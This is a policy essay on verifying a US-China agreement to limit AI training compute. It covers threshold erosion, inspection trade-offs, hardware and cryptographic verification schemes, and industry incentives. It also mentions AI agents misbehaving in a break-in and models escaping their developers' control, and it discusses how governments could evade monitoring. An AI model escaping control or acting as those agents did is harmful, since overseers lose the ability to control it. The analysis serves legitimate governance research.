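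Hidden progress could also make an American government more willing to sign. If American companies had better unpublished methods, an equal cap on compute would leave that lead intact, and inspectors could not count it against them. The Pentagon had a similar hope in 1972, when it accepted equal limits on missile defences but kept the right to do research. It is unclear how long a lead in methods would last, because distillation lets a rival copy much of what a model can do without learning how its developers made it. Companies might have to keep their best models off the market to protect the lead. American officials would also struggle to judge its size, because they could not see China's methods.

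Software progress would have little effect on an agreement to report incidents, because such an agreement does not depend on a threshold. An agreement to declare large runs would slowly lose its value as a warning, since increasingly powerful models would fall below the threshold. Software progress would undermine a cap most, because the United States would have given up its advantage in chips in return for a limit that restrained China a little less each month.

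### Can the limits keep up?

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve, but within three years a threshold that starts at 10^24 operations would have to cover runs too small for inspectors who count chips to find. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the threshold has to drop to 10^21 operations, which a single H100 can do in about a month. Even if the compute needed halves only every eight months, the threshold has to drop to 4.4 × 10^22, which 13 chips can do in 100 days. A threshold that starts at 10^26 would last longer. At the slower rate, it would fall to 4.4 × 10^24 after three years, which would still take about 1,300 chips 100 days.

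Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research, the source of software progress, if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could track the leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers can move to countries outside the agreement, and governments may refuse access to classified work. Interviews would also be of little use once AI systems could do the research. American officials protected research in the ABM Treaty, so persuading Washington to accept these limits may be as hard as verifying China's compliance.

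Governments could also test finished models and restrict those that were too capable, however much compute had gone into them. A good test would detect gains from better methods, distillation and automated research. CAISI already tests Chinese models that are open to the public, but it cannot test one that China keeps secret. Finke adds that nobody has yet defined capability levels that a determined developer could not evade. Testing also happens after the model exists, and a government could never prove that it had deleted every copy. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, as Barnett notes. Tests would therefore be better for finding out that a compute threshold was too high than for replacing it.

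### Revision and exit

Finke assumes that AI will keep improving under a cap and concentrates on how the cap should end. He recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover preparation for AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it lapse. Any country could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

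These terms are sensible for relaxing a limit, but they include little about tightening one. After five years, a fixed threshold would permit about 180 times as much effective compute if the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, and 100,000 times as much if it fell tenfold a year. A review at the end of that period would come far too late. Four months' notice also gives little protection against a rival that already has the chips and needs only a better method.

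Earlier treaties offer some models for faster revision. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to study damage to the ozone layer without setting limits, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on the chemicals responsible two years later. The protocol's members can tighten the cuts on chemicals it already covers, and if they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote binds them all. In 1990 they used this power to replace a 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying gases with a complete phase-out by 2000.

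Arms control has moved more slowly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the major powers' battleship fleets, and their navies began to compete in cruisers. The London treaty capped cruisers eight years later. In November 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention changed its list of banned chemicals for the first time, 20 months after a Novichok nerve agent attack in England. Under the START treaties, commissions of American and Russian officials could settle technical questions, but changing the main limits would have required an amendment, which needed the Senate's consent.

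Scher and colleagues want quicker decisions, so an executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run their agreement, and the parties could change its thresholds after it took effect. But if each country had a veto, a deadlock would leave the threshold unchanged while methods kept improving. The treaty could instead lower the threshold on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to stop. The governments would still have to guess in advance how fast methods would improve. If they planned for a threefold improvement each year and the real rate was tenfold, after three years the threshold would allow models that would have needed 37 times the original limit with the methods available at the start.

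## Commercial models and the secrets an inspection would expose

To keep up as software improves, an AI agreement would need inspectors to look closely at how companies train and use their models. The inspectors would also see work the agreement didn't cover, because a data centre that trains a frontier model may also serve millions of customers, test ideas for the next model and handle work for the armed forces. A rival could use what its inspectors learned there to catch up or to plan an attack.

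Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider it the main obstacle to arms control of every kind, more important than distrust. Under their theory, an AI agreement would need a level of access that could satisfy each government that the other was complying, without giving away too much.

### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

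Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two rivals. One could secretly build new arms, and the other wants to prevent it. Each round goes like this:

1. The monitoring country either attacks or offers a peaceful settlement of their disputes. The "attack" can stand for any costly response, such as sanctions or an arms race.
2. The other country decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer.
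3. If it accepts, it can still try to build the arms in secret, at some cost and with some chance of failure.
4. If the attempt fails, the monitoring country may or may not detect it. If the attempt succeeds, the new arms become obvious, and the monitoring country has to offer more from then on.

Both countries would do better with a deal in which one gives up arming in return for a more generous settlement, because they would avoid the cost of an arms race or a war. The deal holds only if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discount for later rounds, that means

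[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not succeeded. *S* is the two countries' combined savings from a deal, which is the most a cheat could lose. *G* is what the cheat gains if it gets the arms, and *k* is the cost of trying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If a secret attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each round, monitors need at least a 33 per cent chance of catching it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, they need at least an 88 per cent chance. A technology that a country can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

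Satellites and spies sometimes provide enough. When they do not, the monitoring country needs inspectors, who also learn things that would help it in a war. Beyond some level of access, it would do better to attack with what it knows than to keep the deal. If τ_min is the least monitoring that deters cheating and τ_max is the most that the inspected country can safely allow, a deal with inspectors is possible only when

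τ_min ≤ τ_max.

If τ_max were 60 per cent in the example, the two countries could agree to limit the slower programme but not the faster one.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, however much that country wanted to cheat. Full access would expose cheating at once, and the monitoring country could then respond just as it would have without an agreement. So Chinese ambitions alone would not rule out a treaty, although Dodge and Hochberg treat them as a reason to refuse one. But they also doubt that Washington would act on a breach it had detected, a problem the model does not cover.

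In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two countries that both arm and both inspect, as the United States and China would. If the trade-off is too severe for either country, there is no deal.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though Saddam Hussein planned to resume them once sanctions ended. His officials kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work and the office had concealed the weapons programmes, but Saddam also lived in the palaces and relied on the office to protect his life. He had good reason to worry about his safety, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence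 that he had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened up to inspection and the war would not have happened. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have gone to war even after it was satisfied about his weapons.

Between the world wars, the major powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Aircraft were harder to track, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to allow them. The Admiralty admitted that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If French inspectors saw this, France might stop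 believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the Philippines' defences.

A 1951 CIA estimate described the same problem with the Soviet Union: more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but would reveal more American secrets. The agency thought the United States would generally learn more than it revealed, because Soviet society was so closed. Atomic research was an exception, since the Soviet Union knew little about the American work and stood to "gain heavily". If the United States led in AI, its rival would similarly have more to learn from inspections.

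The INF Treaty is the best example of negotiators easing the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. Once Moscow began to accept inspections, American officials had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors entering plants that made stealth equipment and advanced radar. They nicknamed the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

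The final treaty let each country keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant made the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that told the two apart by measuring the second stage through the missile's canister, without showing how the permitted missile worked. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than agreed. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

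American officials often asked for inspections that they did not want at home, which was safe while they expected Moscow to refuse. In 1984 the defence secretary's office proposed free access to every military and government site under the future Chemical Weapons Convention. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States would have to open its own sites too. In 1991 Washington opposed stronger checks on biological weapons, mainly to protect its defensive research. An American demand for intrusive inspections in China today would therefore be weak evidence that the United States would admit Chinese inspectors.

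These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials said about it, and officials can change their minds for political reasons. In 1986, for example, Soviet leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than endanger the country. The failure of a 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers is also ambiguous evidence. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I later succeeded where the freeze had failed because satellites had improved in the meantime. But they acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave it a reason to refuse regardless of the inspections.

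### Which technologies governments have managed to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the problem to two features of the technology itself. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and each visit exposes more when integration is high.

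Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed over time, so there are 29 cases.

| | Easy to tell from civilian uses | Hard to tell from civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Close inspection needed, but fairly safe: nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
| **Many uses** | Inspection risky, but less of it needed: warships, aircraft, artillery | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006 |

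Governments have limited long-range missiles and accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear and chemical plants. They have also limited warships and aircraft, relying on their own intelligence gathering or on strictly limited inspections. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Satellites moved into the dead zone as they took on more military and commercial jobs. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of American-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

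Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the cases strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none counts against it. They coded both the technologies and the results, so the lack of contrary cases is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. They also explain the missile freeze differently from Coe and Vaynman, although Vaynman worked on both studies. They argue that it became possible because, between 1964 and SALT I, the Soviet Union moved its missiles into silos while its space rockets stayed on open launch pads, so American analysts could tell them apart. Both explanations may be true, but the evidence cannot show how much each mattered.

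Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Inspectors could tell military AI from civilian AI only by examining its inner workings, which would reveal too much about everything else that used the AI. They suggest restricting how countries use AI instead of what they may build, although governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

But AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe leave out components such as microprocessors, supporting functions such as communications, and methods of production. They think most of these would also belong in the dead zone, and they know of no agreements to limit them. But they add that governments had little to gain from such limits. The record therefore does not show what would happen if two governments both feared a technology of this kind.

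### Where AI would fall

Frontier models fall in the dead zone because the same file has both civilian and military uses. Companies and armed forces already share these models. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military tools.

Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the Iran war that began in February, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). It reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If one data centre handled both commercial and military requests, a foreign monitor might get warning of an attack just by seeing how busy it was.

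Civilian use of AI models now crosses borders as well. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and warned that removing the models later would take years (The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The weights of these models are public, so an inspector would learn no secrets from them, but a visit to a company could still expose its customers' data and its own changes to the model.

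Training clusters are a better prospect. Daley places them between missiles and biotechnology, because a cluster is a large industrial site but may be used for commercial, scientific and military work. If an agreement banned only military training, inspectors would have to learn the purpose of each run, which would put clusters in the dead zone. A limit on the size of every run would put them closer to warships and aircraft, because inspectors would not need to know what each run was for.

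Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar years. The major powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have removed the need to tell army lorries from delivery vans but at enormous economic cost. A cap on the size of training runs would also restrict civilian work to make military work easier to check, but it would be less drastic because companies could keep using their existing models.

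Companies could also reduce what inspectors saw by training large models in separate buildings that served no customers and did no military work. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, whose inspectors check a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. A visit before the chips and models arrive would expose fewer secrets than one afterwards.

Specialised military systems, such as software that chooses targets for a drone, have few civilian uses. They still belong in the dead zone, because outsiders cannot easily check human control over them, and because they connect to sensors, weapons and communications that armed forces want to hide. A program that advised on launching nuclear weapons would have only one use, so Vaynman and Volpe's grid would place it beside nuclear technology. That placement overstates the prospects for an agreement, since the program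 would sit inside one of the most secret systems a country has.

Negotiators might handle military sites as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think Iran could not safely have accepted more, because the United States might have used inspections there to choose targets. An AI agreement would probably leave out military data centres for the same reason. But a large military data centre could train a frontier model, so each government would depend on its spies to find out whether the other was training one there.

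Chemical weapons may be the most encouraging comparison. The chemical industry reaches into much of the economy, but chemical weapons had only a small place in most armed forces, and governments let inspectors into private plants. AI also has wide civilian use, but its military role is larger. A similar agreement will become harder to reach as armed forces build commercial models into more of their work.

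### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both governments accepted in principle that inspectors might have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Washington wanted seven visits a year, and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. An American government paper from that year concluded that Soviet leaders mainly feared that inspectors would gather information for an attack on their forces. They also disliked giving outsiders authority on Soviet soil.

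Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not results of seismic measurement. The two sides also disagreed about how the visits would work, so a compromise on five might not have been enough to include underground tests in that summer's treaty.

Technical arguments kept the dispute going. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how well this worked depended on the rock, the cost of digging and the other traces it left. Opponents of a ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy and argued that any chance of it was too much, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley, who takes this history from the scholar Nancy Gallagher, expects the same argument over how small a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect.

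Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warned that better instruments do not always make arms control easier, and Daley applies the warning to AI. Even brief reports on how a company used its chips could show how often it ran experiments, and gaps in the reports could show how reliable its equipment was. An analyst who combined the reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements might work out when the company's next model was due. A rival could also store the reports and study them years later with better AI.

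Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what it reports, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up the cycle by extracting more information from each report. It also makes training more efficient, so inspectors have to look for smaller runs.

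The argument is plausible, but Daley does not measure how strong the cycle would be. American officials broke a similar cycle in 1987, when they accepted that limited inspections would miss some cheating. Better analysis helps an agreement if it lets monitors work with less access, as satellites did under SALT I, but hurts it if it lets them learn more secrets from the data they already receive. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger for AI.

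### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

One old remedy is a neutral inspector who sees everything and reports only whether a country is complying. In theory this removes the trade-off, but both governments would have to trust that the inspector was impartial and that the other country's spies had not infiltrated the team, the way the CIA reportedly infiltrated an inspection team in Iraq.

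A computer program could do part of an inspector's job. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one country write a program to screen the requests and answers passing through the other's AI systems. The program could send only "permitted" or "not permitted" back to the country that wrote it. A multinational committee could examine anything the program flagged, using computers with no outside connection. The inspected country would need to be sure that the program could not send anything beyond those verdicts.

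Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. It relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from the hash alone. The check would work like this:

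1. The device calculates hashes of all the traffic between the data centre and the outside world.
2. The other country receives only the hashes. A splitter in the optical cable gives the data centre's owner the same signal, so the owner can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
3. The owner keeps the original data. Later the other country picks hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility.
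4. Computers there repeat the work, check it against the rules and report the result without showing the data to the other country.

Random checks are as useful here as they are for registered chips. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, though they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design covers only declared data centres. It is meant to keep the results of a secret training run from leaving through the cables, but it does not directly stop the run. Someone also has to watch the building to make sure that there is no hidden transmitter and that nobody carries the results out.

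In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, Cankaya describes a full system built around such devices. Confidential data would never leave the monitored site, and the equipment should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitored. But seals alone would not stop a determined government from tampering, so the system also needs cameras, sensors or guards. This could mean stationing foreigners at the site, although the method is meant to keep them away from the company's secrets.

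False alarms are another difficulty. A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one digit in a computer's memory. Cankaya wants both countries to agree in advance on how to investigate, with the owner revealing more at each stage until the cause is clear. Each unexplained fault would then put more secrets at risk, which could start the cycle that Daley describes.

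Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal less. They are a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a company could prove that a recorded training run stayed below the threshold without showing its code or data. Cankaya treats them as a fallback until they mature. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes limits on how quickly anyone can check a computation that relies on an outside source, such as a laboratory test, even when nothing has to stay secret.

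There is little evidence that these methods work. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but did not test the system against a government trying to defeat it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary site visits as usable now, but cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which would include short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The methods that governments could use today are therefore the ones that expose the most secrets.

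Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing government or company secrets. The INF scanner is a precedent, but it only had to show whether a missile was an SS-20. Checking a compute threshold would be similarly narrow, since it would only have to show whether a run was too large. Cankaya doubts that compute totals would be enough to catch secret work and wants evidence that identifies every job the chips run. Rules on research or on a model's abilities would require even more access.

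Governments may also have objections that no device can resolve. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical ones do. It does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Daley proposes that the two countries start testing equipment together before negotiating a treaty, to find out what each device can detect and what secrets it exposes. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, developing and testing methods that the 1996 treaty later adopted. Their work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises in each country.

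## Whether the AI industry would back an agreement

Joint tests of monitoring equipment would need help from the companies that own the data centres. American chemical makers gave that kind of help before the Chemical Weapons Convention, and then lobbied for the treaty. Drug and biotechnology companies resisted inspections under a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the protocol in 2001. Neither industry made the banned weapons, and the drug companies' trade groups had supported the chemical treaty, so comparing the two cases helps show what makes companies accept inspectors.

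### Why chemical makers supported their treaty

In April 1997, days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the Foreign Relations Committee why his industry wanted the treaty. The association had worked on it with the government for about 20 years. According to the Senate hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the association's members at first shared many of the critics' worries. They helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping, and tried them out repeatedly in what Webber called "live fire tests".

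The Chemical Weapons Convention cost chemical companies almost no sales. Some of their ordinary products could be turned into weapons, but the convention lets companies make these for peaceful purposes. For example, it bans phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons, but industry uses both in large quantities and can go on making them. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) mistakenly criticized the treaty for not prohibiting these two chemicals, which armies had used in the First World War.

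Inspectors would also visit few plants. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 sites to file declarations, more than 90 per cent of them on a simple three-page form. It expected about 40 commercial sites a year to receive routine inspections. A company could negotiate in advance what the inspectors would see, and an inspector who leaked its secrets would be personally liable. Webber said protecting those secrets had been the industry's top priority.

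But staying out would have been expensive. The convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States, and its members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. President Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that this could cost American chemical companies "hundreds of millions of dollars" in sales. Sterling Chemicals, which disliked the treaty's terms, estimated that preparing for and completing one inspection would cost $200,000 to $300,000 or more. Forty inspections a year at that price would cost $8 million to $12 million, far less than the sales at risk, although this excludes the cost of paperwork and any stolen secrets.

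The chemical industry also wanted to protect its reputation, and it was already strictly regulated. Congress had voted in 1985 to end the military's production of chemical weapons, and American export controls on their ingredients were the strictest in the world. The treaty would hold foreign companies and governments to standards that American companies already met.

Support was not unanimous. Sterling's president wrote to the committee that he would not accept a foreign team having almost unlimited access to the company's processes, although another senior Sterling executive had signed the association's letter in favour. Kathleen Bailey, a weapons specialist at a government laboratory, described trial inspections in which soil and water samples taken outside two chemical plants revealed confidential details of what the plants made.

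### Why drug makers resisted the protocol

Senator John Kerry listed the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) and the Biotechnology Industry Organization among the supporters of the chemical treaty. In the late 1990s the presidents of both groups wrote to Clinton's national security adviser to oppose "clarification visits" under the biological protocol, according to the trade reporter Lisa Seachrist. An official of the biotechnology group told Seachrist that industrial espionage was "always an issue" when inspectors entered a plant.

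Much of the change comes from what these companies make. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a particular microbe and the conditions in which it grows, and an inspector looking for a biological weapon would want to examine both. The chemical treaty only marginally affected drug companies, whereas the protocol would have opened their main business to visits.

They did not reject every form of inspection. PhRMA said it wanted "a good protocol". A joint paper by PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016) later put online, discussed rules under which visitors and the host government would negotiate access. The host could protect confidential information but would have to make every reasonable effort to answer the visitors' questions another way.

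Refusing also had different consequences. The chemical treaty would have gone ahead without the United States. The protocol needed consensus, so if the United States refused, there would be no treaty and no members to restrict trade with American companies.

### How far industry decided either outcome

The Senate approved the chemical treaty by 74 to 26, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). Approval required 67 votes, so industry's support was decisive only if it won over at least eight senators who would otherwise have voted no, which is possible but unproven. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes an industry leader as saying that senators always acted surprised to hear that chemical companies supported the treaty. Opponents also sought out companies that disliked it, which suggests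 that both sides thought industry's opinion mattered. But presidents of both parties had backed the treaty, and the White House made commitments to senators to win votes.

The treaty had problems despite industry's support. In 1999 the United States was in violation because its declaration was late, and the delay slowed inspections of industry elsewhere, according to the Acronym Institute.

Mahley, the American negotiator in the biological weapons talks, called it "incorrect" to say that drug industry lobbying was behind the US rejection of the draft protocol (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He said the draft would not have made cheating easier to detect and would have put national security and confidential business information at risk. An official has reason to deny giving in to a lobby, but the reasons Mahley gave are credible, since Washington had opposed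 stronger biological checks in 1991 to protect its own defensive research. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, blames both industry scepticism and major differences between governments for slowing the talks.

Mahley also complained in 2010 that the chemical convention was an "albatross" around the neck of the protocol talks, because many people treated it as the model (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The inspection method that the chemical industry had helped design did not suit the drug and biotechnology industries. Chemical companies had planned trial inspections before their treaty was finished, whereas CSIS, a Washington think tank, recruited more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the drug and biotechnology industries to plan theirs years after the rejection.

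Industry probably made the first outcome easier and the second harder, but did not decide either. AI companies may have more influence, because they own the technology and the armed forces rely on it.

### A test for AI companies

Companies in both cases seem to have weighed four things. Let *L* be the profit that a limit would cost a company, and *C* the cost of inspections, including any secrets they expose. *P* is what the company would lose if its country stayed out, and *G* is what it would gain from the agreement in other ways, such as a better reputation or restraints on rivals. A company that looks only at its own interest supports the agreement if

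*P* + *G* > *L* + *C*.

*L* was close to zero for both chemical makers and drug makers. For chemical makers, *C* was modest and *P* was large. Drug makers feared that *C* would be large, and their *P* was negligible.

As with the protocol, if Washington refused an agreement with China, there would be no agreement for American companies to be left out of. Other countries could try to penalize a refusal, as Scher and his colleagues' draft treaty would by keeping AI chips that could lead to superintelligence away from countries that did not join. But that threat would be weak against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, unless allies that make the chips or the machinery to produce them joined in.

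The other costs depend on the kind of company and the kind of agreement:

| | Incident reports | Declared training runs | Cap or pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Some embarrassment | Plans and methods at risk | Hits the main business |
| Chip makers | Almost none | Tracking may put off foreign buyers | Lower demand, unless a deal reopens China |
| Cloud companies | Small | Customers' secrets at risk | Less training to host; customers still use finished models |
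| Open-weight developers | Small, but they cannot see most misuse | Methods at risk, though the models are public | Little effect until they reach the ceiling |

Incident reports pass the test for nearly everyone, because *L* is zero and *C* is small. Developers would have to admit mistakes and might worry that lawyers could use the reports against them. An open-weight developer would often have nothing to report, since it cannot see how people use a model after downloading it.

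A requirement to declare training runs would be closer to the biological protocol. Companies could keep training, but the declarations would reveal their plans and the checks might reveal their methods. A cloud company would have to open its customers' records. A company that rents out chips and trains its own models, as Google does, would face both problems.

Nvidia's actions in 2025 suggest how chip makers might respond to tracking. In May a bill in Congress proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location. In August, after China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in its H20 chip, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, which argued that building such controls into chips would be dangerous and destroy trust in American technology. In December it offered data-centre owners optional software that could show where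 their chips were. Nvidia resisted compulsory controls, which might scare off customers, but was willing to offer voluntary tracking. An agreement that required tracking in every country, including of Huawei's chips, would at least remove the disadvantage to American sellers.

A cap is the hardest agreement for the industry to support because it restricts what frontier developers sell. Chip makers would lose some demand for training, though Plan A would let both countries keep building data centres. Chip makers might also gain if China obtained an end to export controls as part of the deal. This incentive would be the closest parallel in AI to the chemical makers' fear of losing trade. A cap would affect open-weight developers little at first, since their best models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If it were set at today's frontier, they could catch up, and anyone could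 then download a model about as good as the paid ones.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic depends heavily on continued growth. It had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

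Anthropic's revenue had grown 47 per cent in one quarter. If it kept growing that fast for another year, the same commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. If a cap stopped the growth, Anthropic would still owe the money but have far less to pay it with. Its suppliers would also have reason to oppose a cap, because they are counting on those payments.

The figures do not show how much of the growth depends on training better models. Companies could find new uses for existing models, and a data centre built for training can also serve customers. A high cap might therefore do limited damage for a year or two. A long pause, or a ban with a threshold as low as the draft treaty's, would be much harder to reconcile with the contracts.

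### What companies and their employees have said

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

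In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would get the same sort of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Within two days the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

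Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and China would probably object to that combination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserted, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

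Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, much like the chemical makers' trial inspections. The experience could show which records an inspector needs and which secrets are hard to keep from one. But evaluators a company has invited are much less threatening to it than inspectors from China would be.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, asked rival laboratories to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Lower scores are better, and those of OpenAI's own models have fallen from about 0.99 to under 0.8 since GPT-3.5. Laboratories would stop at the limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. Pachocki did not propose a level or a starting date, so nobody can yet say how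 much OpenAI would be giving up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

A perplexity limit, like other tests of finished models, would detect gains from more efficient training. But a foreign inspector would need access to the model to check the score, and someone would have to keep the test text out of the training data.

The accord that six AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September commits them to much less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord's voluntary terms cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

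### The leaked bill and the money

A draft law is better evidence of what a company would accept than an essay, because courts could enforce it. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
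- The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to make its case in a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would register with the department, but the company they were checking could pay them.
- The law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

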